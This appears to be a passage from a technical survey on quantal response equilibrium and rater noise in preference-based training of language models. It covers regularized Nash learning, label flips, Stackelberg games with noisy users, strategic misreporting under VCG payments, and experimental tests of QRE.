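*Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues, 2026) describes the fixed point as "a unique quantal response equilibrium". *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences* (Lee, Hong and colleagues, 2026) also traces the idea of a regularized equilibrium to McKelvey and Palfrey. If the reference policy gives every answer the same probability, the fixed point is exactly the logit quantal response equilibrium of the preference game, with precision λ = 1/τ.

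Other reference policies add $\tau \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)$ to each answer's value, as under reward maximization, and this can break monotonicity. Suppose raters prefer A to B 70% of the time, the reference policy gives A 20% of the time, and τ is 1. The equilibrium gives A only 23% of the time, although A has the higher win rate. The equilibrium is a logit QRE of a game with adjusted payoffs, and the adjustment can outweigh the raters' preferences.

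*Thermal Min-Max Games* (Ichikawa, 2026) gives each player a temperature, which sets how noisily they respond, and a separate prior, which weights strategies before payoffs are considered. QRE is the special case in which the prior has a particular entropy-based form. These terms describe tuned models better than "QRE" alone, because a developer chooses both τ and the reference policy.

The label can also mislead readers about the source of the noise. The players are copies of a language model, and the raters' choices only determine the payoffs. Rater errors change those payoffs, whereas a larger τ changes how strongly the model responds to them. An estimate of λ from a laboratory game is therefore no guide to either the raters' precision or the right τ.

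The assumption of correct beliefs is demanding for people but easy to satisfy here, because both players use the same network and training can compare its answers with samples of its own output. Researchers have used this kind of regularized self-play to compute quantal response equilibria (QRE) in ordinary games. *A Unified Approach to Reinforcement Learning, Quantal Response Equilibria* (Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues, 2022) presented the first algorithm to shrink the error by a constant factor per step in games with several moves using only gradient information. *Revisiting Regularized Policy Optimization for Stable and Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested a method that combines KL and entropy regularization on a small counting game, and the method's policies converged to the QRE. The equilibrium was close to optimal play with a coefficient of 0.03 and much more random with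 a coefficient of 1.

### Rater noise with two answers

With only two answers, the equilibrium has a simple formula. Let p be the probability that a random rater prefers A to B. Against an opponent who gives A with probability q, A wins a share $\tfrac12 q + p(1-q)$ of comparisons and B wins $(1-p)q + \tfrac12(1-q)$. The difference is $p - \tfrac12$ whatever q is, so the opponent's policy doesn't matter. Tuning therefore shifts the log odds of A by

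$$\frac{p - \tfrac12}{\tau} \quad\text{at the equilibrium,}\qquad \frac{\log\frac{p}{1-p}}{\tau} \quad\text{under reward maximization.}$$

The table shows how often the tuned policy gives A when τ is 0.1 and the reference policy is even.

| Raters who prefer A | Reward maximization | Regularized equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| 51% | 60% | 52% |
| 60% | 98% | 73% |
| 70% | 99.98% | 88% |
| 90% | over 99.99% | 98% |
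| 100% | 100% | 99.3% |

The log odds of the vote grow without limit as raters approach unanimity, but a win rate can't exceed 1. With two answers, the equilibrium can shift the policy's log odds by at most 1/(2τ), so the penalty stays effective even when every rater chooses A.

The same τ weighs divergence against reward in one column of the table and against win probability in the other. Reward and win probability have different units, so the table doesn't show that equilibria are inherently more cautious. For the 70% vote, reward maximization with τ = 0.42 also gives A 88% of the time. But the two methods treat votes of different sizes differently, and rescaling τ doesn't remove that difference.

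Under reward maximization, halving the raters' precision b has the same effect as doubling the penalty τ, but at the equilibrium the two effects differ. Suppose A is better by 1 unit, b is 3, τ is 0.2 and the reference policy is even. The equilibrium gives A 91% of the time. Halving b lowers this to 83%, while doubling τ lowers it to 76%. When raters are already precise, extra precision only slightly raises the probability that they vote for the better response.

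A limit on what each vote can contribute also matters when raters disagree. In *Aggregation Rules Induced by KL-Regularised Preference Dynamics on Networks*, Vojnović (2026) considers agents who tune models on their own preference data while observing one another. In one example, an agent with a quarter of the influence prefers A to B by 6 reward units, and agents with the other three quarters prefer B by 1 unit. Adding the rewards, weighted by influence, favours A by 1.5 to 0.75. A rule based on win rates picks B, because a 6-unit preference can't do more than make A win nearly every comparison. With win rates measured from an even split and weighted in the same way, A's side gets about 0.125 and B's side gets 0.17.

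A fitted gap of 6 might reflect either strong feelings or steady attention, because votes depend only on the product of precision and value. Adding up separately fitted rewards therefore gives extra weight to groups that happen to be consistent. A rule based on win rates limits this advantage, but it also ignores real differences in how much people care. Fitting one Bradley-Terry model to the pooled votes on this pair wouldn't recover those differences either, since A wins only 45% of those votes.

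Maximizing average reward and maximizing win rate can favor different policies even when one Bradley-Terry model fits every pair. Munos and colleagues give an example in which three answers have rewards of 0, 2.20 and 0.69, and the policy must give the first answer exactly twice as often as the second. The highest average reward, 0.73, comes from giving only the first two answers. But a policy that always gives the third wins 50.5% of comparisons against that mixture, because an occasional excellent answer raises the average reward more than the win rate. Munos and colleagues note that a strong KL penalty can restrict the policy in a similar way.

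### Labels that flip at random

A simple model of slips supposes that every recorded choice is wrong with the same probability e, whichever answers the rater is comparing. The observed preference is then

$$\tilde P(y \succ y') = (1-e)\,P(y \succ y') + e\,P(y' \succ y) = \tfrac12 + (1-2e)\big[P(y \succ y') - \tfrac12\big]$$

Flips pull every probability towards one half by the same factor. In the fixed-point condition, the differences between win rates shrink by 1 − 2e, which has the same effect as dividing by a larger τ. The equilibrium with noisy labels is therefore exactly the equilibrium with clean labels and a coefficient of

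$$\frac{\tau}{1-2e}$$

If 70% of raters prefer A and 20% of labels flip, 62% of the observed labels favor A. With τ = 0.1 and an even reference policy, the equilibrium then gives A 77% of the time, compared with 88% if no labels flipped. A developer who knew the flip rate could restore 88% by lowering τ to 0.06. For a fixed τ, the equilibrium approaches the reference policy as the flip rate approaches one half, because the labels lose all information about which response raters prefer.

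The unregularized equilibrium doesn't change as long as e is below one half. Flips shrink every majority by the same proportion, so a policy that won at least half its comparisons before still does. In the example with three groups, the policy stays at 35%, 35% and 30% for any such e. Random flips do harm only because they weaken the votes relative to the penalty.

Reward maximization has no such simple correction. A 20% flip rate reduces the log odds of a 70% vote from 0.85 to 0.49 (58% of the original) and those of a 99% vote from 4.60 to 1.35 (29%), so no single value of τ offsets both. Flips can also break the cycle condition. If clean choices follow Bradley-Terry, with A preferred to B 90% of the time, B to C 90%, and A to C 98.8%, the noisy votes are 74%, 74% and 79%. Given the first two, the third would have to be 89% under Bradley-Terry.

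A developer needs an estimate of e to use the correction, and can't get one from single votes. An observed 62% might come from a 70% majority with flips or a 62% majority without any. Repeated comparisons help if raters have fixed preferences, because a rater who slips 20% of the time gives the same answer twice in 68% of cases. If the raters are evenly torn, the same inconsistency doesn't come from flipping an underlying choice, and the correction would exaggerate their preferences.

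### Very noisy raters

Bradley-Terry noise doesn't shrink every majority in proportion, but it nearly does when raters are very imprecise. Near zero, the logistic curve is almost a straight line with a slope of ¼, so when b is small,

$$P(y \succ y') \approx \tfrac12 + \tfrac{b}{4}\,\big[r(y) - r(y')\big]$$

Averaging over the opponent's answers turns r(y′) into a constant, which doesn't affect the policy. The fixed-point condition becomes

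$$\log \pi^*(y) \approx \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y) + \frac{b\,r(y)}{4\tau} + \text{constant}$$

A Bradley-Terry model that fixes precision at 1 learns the reward b·r(y), so this equilibrium is also the solution to reward maximization with a KL coefficient of 4τ. The problem is effectively no longer a game, because each answer's advantage is the same against any opponent.

The approximation works well even when the vote is far from evenly split. For a 70% vote with τ = 0.1, the equilibrium produces A 88% of the time, and reward maximization with a coefficient of 0.4 produces it 89% of the time. For a 90% vote, the figures are 98.2% and 99.6%. The equilibrium is always less responsive because the logistic curve's slope never exceeds ¼, a limit that Lee and colleagues also use. The factor of 4 is specific to the logistic curve. If the noise in a comparison is normal with a standard deviation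 of 1, the slope near zero is about 0.4 and the factor is 2.5.

This result also connects the game to preference matching, in which a policy gives each answer as often as raters prefer it. Matching requires an even reference policy and a reward-maximization coefficient of 1, so the corresponding τ in the game is about ¼. At that value, the equilibrium roughly reproduces close votes but understates lopsided ones, giving A 60% of the time for a 60% vote, 69% for a 70% vote and 83% for a 90% vote.

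### When noise differs between pairs

Both corrections work only if noise affects all comparisons equally. If raters flip 10% of labels on an easy prompt and 40% on a hard one, a τ of 0.1 acts like 0.125 on the first and 0.5 on the second. A developer could in principle set a different τ for each prompt, but that would not correct for noise that varies among answers to the same prompt.

Suppose the three groups of raters are equally common. Each answer then loses to one of the others by two to one, and the unregularized equilibrium gives each answer a third of the time. If a quarter of the labels flip, but only when raters compare A with B, the equilibrium changes to 40% A, 40% B and 20% C. C's share falls even though C isn't in the noisy comparison, because a closer contest between A and B makes C less useful as a reply. If one answer had a majority over each of the others, flip rates that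 differed between comparisons would leave the unregularized equilibrium unchanged, as long as they all stayed below one half.

Correlated errors can also make the equilibrium favor one of two equally good answers. In an earlier example, A was slightly better than its near-copy A′, and an unrelated answer C was exactly as good as A′. Raters chose A over A′ 87% of the time, because their errors on the two versions cancelled, but chose A over C only 64% of the time. With a uniform reference policy and τ = 0.1, the equilibrium gives A 79%, C 18% and A′ 3%. C appears six times as often as A′, even though the two are equally good and raters split evenly between them, because raters can easily see that A′ is worse than A.

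No choice of τ corrects a bias that raters share. If 60% of raters would prefer A after a fact-check, but a confident tone leads 60% of them to choose B, the equilibrium at τ = 0.1 gives A 27% of the time instead of the 73% it would give with fact-checked ratings. Lowering τ reduces A's share further.

### Which equilibrium does training reach?

In practice, training uses individual choices, not exact probabilities. Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues (2025), in *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, treat each label as a random draw that equals 1 with probability P(y ≻ y′) and 0 otherwise. The payoff is an average of these probabilities, so with fresh labels the draws average out to the right value. Randomness in single labels then slows training without changing its target. Log odds don't average out as the payoff does. If 70% of people prefer A, ten raters will all choose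 A about 3% of the time, and a reward fitted to those votes alone would be infinite. Even with the averaged payoff, the equilibrium inherits the errors of a preference model trained on a small fixed dataset.

The obvious procedure is to compute the best reply to the current policy, adopt it and repeat. Vojnović proves that this converges if τ is above ½, but it can cycle at lower values. In the example with three equally common groups and an even reference policy, the procedure spirals away from the equilibrium when τ is below about 0.096. The policy would then keep changing, but not because of the raters' noise or the randomness the penalty preserves.

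Smaller steps avoid the problem. Munos and colleagues' algorithm, Nash-MD, trains each new policy against a mixture of the current policy and the reference policy. They prove that after T steps the divergence between the equilibrium and the latest policy is at most 8/(τ²(T+1)). Many older methods guarantee only that the average of all past policies converges, so a developer would have to store them all. Nash-MD's guarantee assumes exact control over every answer's probability. For neural networks, Tiapkin and colleagues show that ordinary self-play reaches the regularized equilibrium if the penalty is strong enough, and that this condition is unnecessary if each round also keeps the new policy close to the previous one.

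The choice of opponent can change both the course of training and the policy it produces. In a test on summarizing text, Munos and colleagues kept the blend fixed, although the theory requires phasing it out. Blends with a weight of 0.125 to 0.375 on the reference policy did best. The policy trained with a weight of 0.125 beat one trained only against the reference policy in 84% of comparisons. Another language model judged the summaries, so the result reflects that model's preferences, but it confirms that a best reply to a fixed opponent differs from an equilibrium policy.

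### How far is it from the unregularized equilibrium?

Social choice theorists call the unregularized equilibrium a maximal lottery, a probability distribution over options that wins at least half the time against every alternative. Vojnović traces the idea to Kreweras in 1965 and Fishburn in 1984, and notes that researchers who study learning from comparisons call it the von Neumann winner.

The KL penalty costs the policy some of this guarantee. At the regularized equilibrium, no opponent q can bring the policy's regularized payoff below one half. Moving the penalties to the other side gives

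$$P(\pi^* \succ q) \;\ge\; \tfrac12 + \tau D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^*\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) - \tau D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) \;\ge\; \tfrac12 - \tau \log\frac{1}{\pi_{\min}}$$

where $\pi_{\min}$ is the smallest probability that the reference policy gives any answer. The last step holds because no policy's divergence from the reference can exceed $\log(1/\pi_{\min})$. Vojnović proves this bound. With two answers, an even reference policy and τ = 0.1, the policy can fall short of one half by at most 0.07. For a 70% vote, the actual shortfall against an opponent that always gives A is 0.02.

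For language models the bound is usually too weak to be useful. Vojnović notes that it is informative only when $\tau \log(1/\pi_{\min})$ is below ½, since a lower bound of zero or less on the win rate holds for every policy. The OPT model can produce roughly $10^{470}$ strings of 100 tokens, so its least likely string has a probability of at most $10^{-470}$, and τ would have to be below 0.0005 for the bound to be informative.

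The first inequality gives a more useful guarantee. An opponent might give only one kind of answer, such as refusals, but keep the reference policy's proportions within that kind. If this kind makes up 10% of the reference policy's output, the opponent's divergence is log 10, or 2.3. The regularized equilibrium wins against it at least 27% of the time when τ is 0.1, and at least 48% when τ is 0.01. The guarantee is weak only against kinds of answer that the reference policy almost never gives.

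Rater noise weakens the guarantee on how well the policy performs against people's true preferences. If labels flip at rate e, τ/(1 − 2e) replaces τ in the bound, so a flip rate of 20% raises the largest possible shortfall by two thirds.

### Giving bad outcomes more weight

A win rate is an average, so it can hide large differences between opponents. An answer that wins half its comparisons with every opponent has the same average as one that wins 90% against half of its opponents and 10% against the rest. Horwitz and colleagues propose risk-sensitive preference games, which replace the average with a convex risk measure, a tool from finance that can give more weight to bad outcomes. One such measure, conditional value at risk, averages only the worst outcomes. Over the worst half of opponents, the first answer scores 50% and the second 10%. With equal reference probabilities and τ = 0.1,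 the best reply to this mix of opponents would give the first answer about 55 times as often as the second.

The game still has a symmetric equilibrium under the new payoff, and the fixed-point condition has the same form, with the risk-adjusted win rate replacing the average. One copy of the model can therefore still learn by playing itself. The proof of fast convergence holds only if the risk measure's distortion of win rates is small relative to τ.

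Horwitz and colleagues want to distinguish answers that divide people from answers that most find acceptable, but their main analysis averages over raters before measuring risk over the opponent's answers. After that averaging, an answer that every rater prefers half the time looks the same as one that half of raters always prefer. Separating them requires a risk measure over groups of raters. The framework allows this, but the developer must know which group each rater belongs to.

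Slips complicate the choice of data. Uniform flips change conditional value at risk by the same factor of 1 − 2e as ordinary win rates, so correcting τ still works if the developer knows the preference probabilities. Using single votes is more dangerous because it would make ordinary inconsistency look like a hidden hazard. For example, if an answer wins 70% of the time against every opponent, its score over the worst half of opponents is 70%. Computed from individual votes, the score is 40%, because the worst half of the votes includes all the ones it lost.

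Estimating a risk measure from only a few opponents usually adds a further bias. Horwitz and colleagues correct for this bias by tracking it during training. In a simulated Bradley-Terry game with 15 samples per step, the correction reduced the remaining squared error about fiftyfold. In their language-model experiments, risk-adjusted policies had better safety scores than ordinary ones, with no statistically significant loss in win rate.

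## What changes when people respond to the model as well as judge it?

In the preference game, the players are copies of a language model, and people only determine the payoffs. People become players when they act on what a model tells them, or when they choose their votes based on how they expect training to use those votes. The noise in their choices then affects how others behave towards them, as well as what a reward model learns.

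### A user advised by several providers

Suppose a doctor consults several AI systems about which drug to prescribe. Each provider wants the patient to recover but also wants to sell a particular company's drugs. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) studies when competition between such providers serves the user as well as a single provider who shares the user's goals would.

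In their game, each provider first commits to a rule for how its system converses, for example by deploying a model with fixed weights. The user knows these rules, talks to each system separately for a set number of rounds, and then chooses an action. Everyone's payoff lies between 0 and 1 and depends on the action and on facts the user can't observe directly. The providers' rules form a Nash equilibrium.

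The main condition is that some weighted average of the providers' payoffs comes close to the user's. With weights $w_i$ that sum to one and a constant c,

$$\Big|\sum_i w_i U_i(a,y) + c - u(a,y)\Big| \le \varepsilon$$

for every action a and every state of the facts y, where $U_i$ is provider i's payoff and u is the user's. Suppose there are two drug companies, and each provider gains an extra 0.2 when the doctor prescribes its sponsor's drug. The average of their payoffs is the patient's benefit plus 0.1 whichever drug the doctor picks, so the constant removes the difference and ε is zero. If the doctor can also prescribe nothing, the average favours both drugs over no treatment by 0.1, and the smallest possible ε is 0.05. Competition cancels each provider's bias towards its own product, but not a bias that all the providers share.

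To see why the condition helps, let V be the user's equilibrium payoff and V* the payoff from a single provider with the user's own goals. Suppose that if any one provider switched to the rule that single provider would use, the user would get at least V* and would act the same way whichever provider had switched. In equilibrium no provider gains by switching, so the weighted average of their payoffs can't rise. That average matches the user's payoff to within ε, so V* − ε ≤ V + ε, and the user gets at least V* − 2ε.

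The argument works if the ideal provider's conversation reveals exactly which action is best. If it reveals only roughly how good each action is, a perfectly rational user might switch between two nearly equal actions depending on which provider spoke. Collina and colleagues therefore also study a user who honestly reports the expected value of each action in every round, then chooses by the logit rule with precision λ. If two sets of beliefs differ by at most x for every action, the user's choice probabilities differ by a factor of at most $e^{2\lambda x}$, so approximate knowledge is enough for the argument to work. Only the user is noisy in this equilibrium, whereas the providers would also be noisy in a standard quantal response equilibrium.

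The resulting theorem guarantees the user the best payoff attainable with everyone's information, minus 2ε, an error from imperfect communication, and log(n)/λ for noisy choice among n actions. It roughly requires the user's information to be less useful to someone who already has the providers' information, as when the user and providers have noisy readings of the same signal. The communication error grows with λ because a more precise user reacts more sharply to small differences in belief.

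The guarantee is very weak in practice. With two actions and ε = 0, the formula requires about $10^{22}$ rounds of conversation to guarantee a payoff within 0.3 of the best possible. A different version of the game, in which the user tries all the systems and then deals only with the best one, avoids this problem. Any provider who switched to the ideal rule would win the user, so the outcome would be the same whoever switched. The user gets at least V* − 2ε with no assumption about how information is shared, but this result assumes that the user chooses without noise.

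Collina and colleagues tested the condition on payoffs by giving a language model 100 variations of a prompt for rating films and treating each variation as a rater. Measured against average human ratings, the best weighted combination of these raters had a mean squared error at least 70% lower than the best single rater's, but a simple average did worse than the best single rater. These results support the idea behind the condition but don't establish that it holds, because the theorem limits the largest error and the experiment measured an average error.

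### How much can a noisy chooser lose?

The log(n)/λ term follows from the fact that logit choice maximizes expected payoff plus 1/λ times entropy. Let p be the logit probabilities, H(p) their entropy and $u_{\max}$ the value of the best action. Always choosing the best action has an entropy of zero and scores $u_{\max}$ on this objective. The logit probabilities must score at least as well, so

$$\sum_a p(a)\,u(a) + \frac{H(p)}{\lambda} \;\ge\; u_{\max}$$

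The expected loss is therefore at most H(p)/λ. Entropy is highest when all n actions are equally likely, where it equals log n, so the loss is at most (log n)/λ.

The loss never reaches the bound, because that would require choosing every action equally often, and a chooser who does so values them all equally and loses nothing. With two actions, the largest possible loss is about 0.28/λ, while the bound is 0.69/λ. This loss occurs when the gap in value is about 1.28/λ, where mistakes are both frequent and large enough to matter. With ten actions, the largest loss is 1.10/λ and the bound is 2.30/λ.

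*Inverse Game Theory for Stackelberg Games* (Wu, Fang and colleagues, 2022) cites experiments that estimated λ at between 4 and 16 when payoffs run from 0 to 1. At λ = 4, noise in a person's choices lowers their expected payoff by at most 0.07 with two actions and 0.28 with ten. These losses are calculated from the payoffs the person believes they face, so a user whom an AI system has misled can lose much more.

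### Leading a noisy follower

The loss can also be larger when someone else sets the options knowing how the person will respond. In a Stackelberg game, a leader commits to a strategy and a follower responds after observing it. If the follower responds by a quantal rule and the leader chooses the best strategy given that rule, the result is a quantal Stackelberg equilibrium.

In this example, a provider's system recommends products. It can make an honest recommendation, which suits the user, or a promoted one, which earns the provider a commission. Each cell gives the provider's payoff and then the user's.

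| | User follows | User ignores |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Promoted | 2, −1 | 0, 0 |

The provider commits to promoting products in a share s of its recommendations. The user knows s but can't tell which recommendations are promoted. Following is worth 1 − 2s to the user on average, so the user follows with probability σ(λ(1 − 2s)), and the provider earns

$$(1+s)\,\sigma\big(\lambda(1-2s)\big)$$

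The table shows the provider's best choice of s for users with different levels of precision.

| λ | Promoted share | User follows | Provider earns | User earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 100% | 45% | 0.90 | −0.45 |
| 1 | 28% | 61% | 0.78 | 0.27 |
| 3 | 20% | 86% | 1.03 | 0.52 |
| 10 | 34% | 96% | 1.29 | 0.31 |
| ∞ | 50% | 100% | 1.50 | 0 |

At λ = 0.2, the provider exploits the user's noise and profits because the user's mistakes are predictable. Every recommendation is promoted. The user would do better to ignore them all, as a perfectly rational user would, but still follows them 45% of the time.

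But more precision doesn't always help the user. A perfectly rational user follows whenever following is no worse than ignoring, so the provider can promote products half the time and leave the user with nothing. A user with λ = 3 starts following less often well before the promoted share reaches half, which gives the provider a reason to promote less. This fits Collina and colleagues' suggestion that a user might deliberately commit to quantal response. Lower precision helps the user only if the provider adjusts to it. If the promoted share stayed at 20%, a perfectly rational user would earn 0.61, more than the 0.52 in the table.

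The equilibrium also depends on the leader anticipating how the follower's behaviour will change. Milec, Černý and colleagues (2020), in *Complexity and Algorithms for Exploiting Quantal Opponents in Large Two-Player Games*, contrast this equilibrium with a quantal Nash equilibrium, in which the rational player takes the noisy player's probabilities as fixed. A provider who did this would always promote products, because promotion earns more whenever the user follows. At λ = 3, the user would then follow only 5% of the time, and the provider would earn 0.09 instead of 1.03.

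Designing a strategy around a noisy opponent is risky if the opponent is more rational than expected. Milec and colleagues tested this in a version of the card game Goofspiel with simulated opponents. A strategy designed for a logit opponent earned 2.41 more than the game's equilibrium value, compared with 1.19 more for an approximate Nash strategy. But a perfectly rational opponent could gain 3.85 against the specialized strategy and only 0.12 against the approximate Nash strategy.

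### Learning the follower's payoffs

A leader who doesn't know the follower's payoffs can estimate them from the follower's responses, and noise in those responses makes this easier. If a perfectly rational user follows honest recommendations, the leader learns only that they have positive value to the user. Suppose instead that the user's choices are noisy, with λ = 3, and that the user follows 95% of the time when every recommendation is honest and 50% of the time when half are promoted. The log odds of following are about 3 and 0. Dividing by λ gives average values of 1 and 0, so an honest recommendation is worth 1 and a promoted one is worth −1.

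Wu and colleagues prove that this works generally. If the leader has m actions and can observe the follower's exact choice probabilities, it can work out all the payoff differences that affect the follower's choices from the responses to m suitable strategies. If the leader sees only individual choices, it needs more observations, but far fewer than in the worst case for a perfectly rational follower, where the number can grow exponentially with the size of the game.

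Wu and colleagues treat λ as known. From choices alone, one can estimate only the product of λ and the payoffs, but a leader needs only that product to predict the follower's responses and choose the best strategy. A provider can therefore learn to exploit users without knowing whether they are imprecise or don't care much, though anyone measuring the harm to users would need to know which is true.

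A leader who ignores noise in the follower's choices can also pick a much worse strategy. In an example from Wu and colleagues, the follower gets 0.9 from the first action and 1 from the second, whatever the leader does. A perfectly rational follower always takes the second action, so a leader who expects one picks strategy A, which gives the leader 1.1 in that case, over strategy B, which gives 0.9. But if the follower takes the first action, A gives the leader −99 and B gives 100. At λ = 7.6, the follower takes the first action 32% of the time, and the leader averages about −31 with A and 32 with B.

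A leader can choose a strategy partly to learn about the follower. In *Active Inverse Methods in Stackelberg Games with Bounded Rationality*, Chen, Lei and colleagues (2025) propose a leader who balances immediate cost against how informative the follower's response will be. In simulations, this leader reached the equilibrium faster than one who didn't explore. In *Actions Speak What You Want*, Chen, Wang and Yang (2023) extend the problem to interactions with many steps, where the follower may plan ahead and the leader never sees the follower's rewards. They prove that the leader's average shortfall from the best strategy shrinks towards zero as the interactions continue.

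### Judging what the system could do

Raters can respond to a system without trying to influence it. For example, a rater might compare two videos of a self-driving car behind a slow vehicle. The car overtakes in one and waits in the other. Overtaking saves time worth 2 units, and a crash is worth −10. If the rater has precision b = 1 and thinks such a car would crash in 5% of attempts to overtake, they prefer overtaking 82% of the time. If they think the risk is 25%, they prefer it 38% of the time. The rater's values and precision are the same in both cases, and neither video shows a crash.

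Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, model how raters' beliefs about a system affect their votes. They apply the Bradley-Terry formula to how good each action would be if the system then behaved as the rater expects. They tested whether beliefs affect votes in a simulated driving experiment. One group watched a video of the car driving safely, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a control group saw neither. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of videos of legal driving, in which one video was faster and the other more cautious.

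The researchers recruited 259 people and kept 146 after attention and quality checks, then randomly removed a few to leave 46 in each group. They analysed only answers given with extremely high confidence and averaged them for each person. Participants who had seen the crash chose the cautious video more often than those who had seen safe driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small. If we draw one person at random from each of these two groups, the one who saw the crash is 31 percentage points more likely than the other to have the more cautious average. Neither group differed significantly from the control group.

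The experiment shows that what raters see beforehand can change their votes, but it is weaker evidence of why. Watching a crash might make people more cautious about driving in general. Participants' written comments suggest that beliefs about the car played a part, since those who had seen the crash described its abilities less favourably. The study excluded more than 40% of the people it recruited, and it didn't test comparisons of written answers.

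Whether this influence makes training worse depends on how accurate the beliefs are. Dandekar and colleagues trained a simulated agent to cross a grid with cliffs, using labels from simulated raters who made different assumptions about how often it moved at random. When the agent moved at random half the time, labels from raters who knew this led to an average return of −7.36, compared with −8.45 for raters who assumed it never did. Accurate beliefs gave the best result at three of the four rates of random movement. When the rate was 10%, assuming that the agent never moved at random worked better.

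Changing b can't correct a rater's mistaken belief, because the belief changes the difference in value that the rater perceives. Showing all raters the same misleading demonstration gives them a shared bias, while mistaken beliefs that come from different experiences with similar systems look like disagreement about values. Dandekar and colleagues recommend showing raters representative samples of the current system's behaviour and updating those samples during training. They warn that a developer could manipulate votes by selecting which demonstrations raters see.

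### Misreporting on purpose

A strategic rater votes for whatever will produce the outcome they want. Suppose two people must share one system, and a developer picks the answer with the higher total reward. The first person values A 1 unit more than B, and the second values B 2 units more than A. With b = 1, the first person's honest votes favour A 73% of the time, and the developer correctly picks B. If the first person instead votes for A 95% of the time, their fitted reward gap rises from 1 to 3, and the developer picks A.

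Random slips would have pulled the first person's votes towards 50%. Strategic voting pushes them away from 50%, so in a Bradley-Terry model they look like strong feelings or high precision. This rater would do well on a consistency check, and collecting more votes would only make the false estimate more certain. The best misreport also depends on how the developer combines votes, so changing that rule can change how people vote.

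*Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (Landolt, Maddux and colleagues, 2026) uses payments to remove the incentive to misreport. It studies a planner who divides a task among people with private costs, such as a grid operator asking households to shift their electricity use. The planner asks each person to compare possible allocations, estimates their costs with a Bradley-Terry model, and chooses the allocation with the lowest total estimated cost. Payments follow the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) rule, which charges or rewards people for their effect on everyone else.

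In the example of the shared system, suppose each unit is worth a dollar. If the first person's exaggerated votes change the outcome from B to A, they gain \$1 but must pay the \$2 that the change costs the second person. Exaggerating no longer pays. More generally, person i receives

$$\text{payment}_i = \min_a \hat J_{-i}(a) - \hat J_{-i}(\hat a)$$

where $\hat J_{-i}$ is the estimated total cost to everyone else and $\hat a$ is the chosen allocation. The first term doesn't depend on person i's votes. After subtracting their own cost, person i does best when the planner minimizes the sum of that cost and the others' estimated costs. Honest votes lead the planner to do this, apart from estimation error.

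Landolt and colleagues prove that the most a person can gain by misreporting shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of comparisons. They also simulated an electricity market with 1,000 comparisons per person. When a person overstated their cost parameters by 0.2, the largest gain across the runs was 0.22 if the planner paid people their estimated costs and 0.01 under the VCG rule.

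Honest votes in this model are still noisy. A truthful person chooses with the probabilities in the Bradley-Terry formula, so someone who carefully picks the better option every time appears to have very large costs. The planner therefore needs to know each person's precision, which votes alone can't reveal. Landolt and colleagues solve this by adding known payments to the options. If d is how much more the person values A than B in dollars, and A comes with m dollars more than B, then

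$$\log\frac{P(A \succ B)}{P(B \succ A)} = b\,(d + m)$$

Suppose a person chooses A 70% of the time without payments and 40% of the time when B comes with an extra dollar. The log odds fall from 0.85 to −0.41, so b is about 1.25 per dollar, and A is worth about \$0.68 more than B. Landolt and colleagues use a simpler procedure. They offer two identical allocations with different payments, so d is zero and the choices depend only on b. The error in the estimated costs is inversely proportional to b, so a person with half the b must answer about four times as many questions for the same accuracy.

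Both methods assume that a person is equally precise about money and about the options. This is doubtful for identical allocations, since almost anyone can see that two dollars is more than one, while comparing two long answers is difficult. The approach also requires people to have a personal stake in the outcome. A household cares when its heating goes off, but a hired rater may never use the language model. If choosing B pays an extra dollar, that rater may choose B just for the dollar, and the choice is then no evidence of which answer is better.

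## How well does quantal response fit behaviour in experimental games?

Nobody can observe how much a rater values an answer, so it is hard to check whether raters' errors follow a given formula. Games played for money allow a more direct check, because the experimenter sets the payoffs. These experiments can test both assumptions behind quantal response equilibrium (QRE): that players choose noisily, and that they have correct beliefs about what other players will do. The evidence is much stronger for noisy choice than for correct beliefs.

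### Early successes

McKelvey and Palfrey (1995) fitted logit QRE to several experimental data sets by choosing the precision λ that made the observed choices most probable. One of these data sets, which Turocy revisits, came from Jack Ochs's experiments with lopsided versions of matching pennies.

A larger and more recent experiment with the same type of game shows why the model appealed to economists. Hoelzemann, Webb and Xie (2024), in *Non-Parametric Identification and Testing of Quantal Response Equilibrium*, had 100 students in Vienna play 200 matching pennies games each, with payoffs that changed from game to game. In the three versions below, Column gets €16 for a mismatch and €8 otherwise. Row gets €8 for a mismatch, €16 when the players choose Down and Right, and the amount in the first column of the table when they choose Up and Left. The observed rates come from logistic curves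 that the researchers fitted to the 10,000 choices in each role. The QRE predictions use a λ of 0.6 per euro, chosen to fit these three games.

| Row's payoff for Up and Left | Nash: Up, Left | Logit QRE: Up, Left | Observed: Up, Left |
|---|---|---|---|
| €16 | 50%, 50% | 50%, 50% | 47%, 45% |
| €28 | 50%, 29% | 59%, 31% | 55%, 31% |
| €40 | 50%, 20% | 63%, 22% | 63%, 20% |

Row chose Up more often as Row's own payoff from Up rose, an effect that QRE predicts and Nash equilibrium rules out. The two theories predict Column's choices about equally well, so QRE fits better here only because it predicts Row's choices better.

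Researchers reported similar successes in auctions, bargaining, coordination games and other settings. In 2004, the economists Colin Camerer, Teck-Hua Ho and Juin-Kuan Chong wrote that QRE almost always explains the direction in which people depart from Nash equilibrium, and that it should replace Nash as the standard benchmark. Some improvement in fit is automatic, because a very large λ brings QRE arbitrarily close to a Nash equilibrium, but the improvement was often large.

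### A model that can fit anything

Haile and colleagues questioned how strongly a good fit supports QRE. Applications of QRE almost always assume that the noise terms on a player's options are drawn independently from the same distribution. Haile and colleagues proved that if a researcher drops either independence or the shared distribution, QRE can exactly match any behaviour in any single game, provided that players choose every option at least occasionally.

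The observed choice frequencies determine what each option pays on average, so the proof only has to find noise for each player that produces that player's choices. For example, a player with two options might choose Up 90% of the time even though Up pays 1 unit less than Down. If the noise terms must be independent but can have different distributions, the kind of lopsided noise described earlier can produce this behaviour by adding more than 1 unit to Up's payoff nine times out of ten and subtracting a large amount otherwise.

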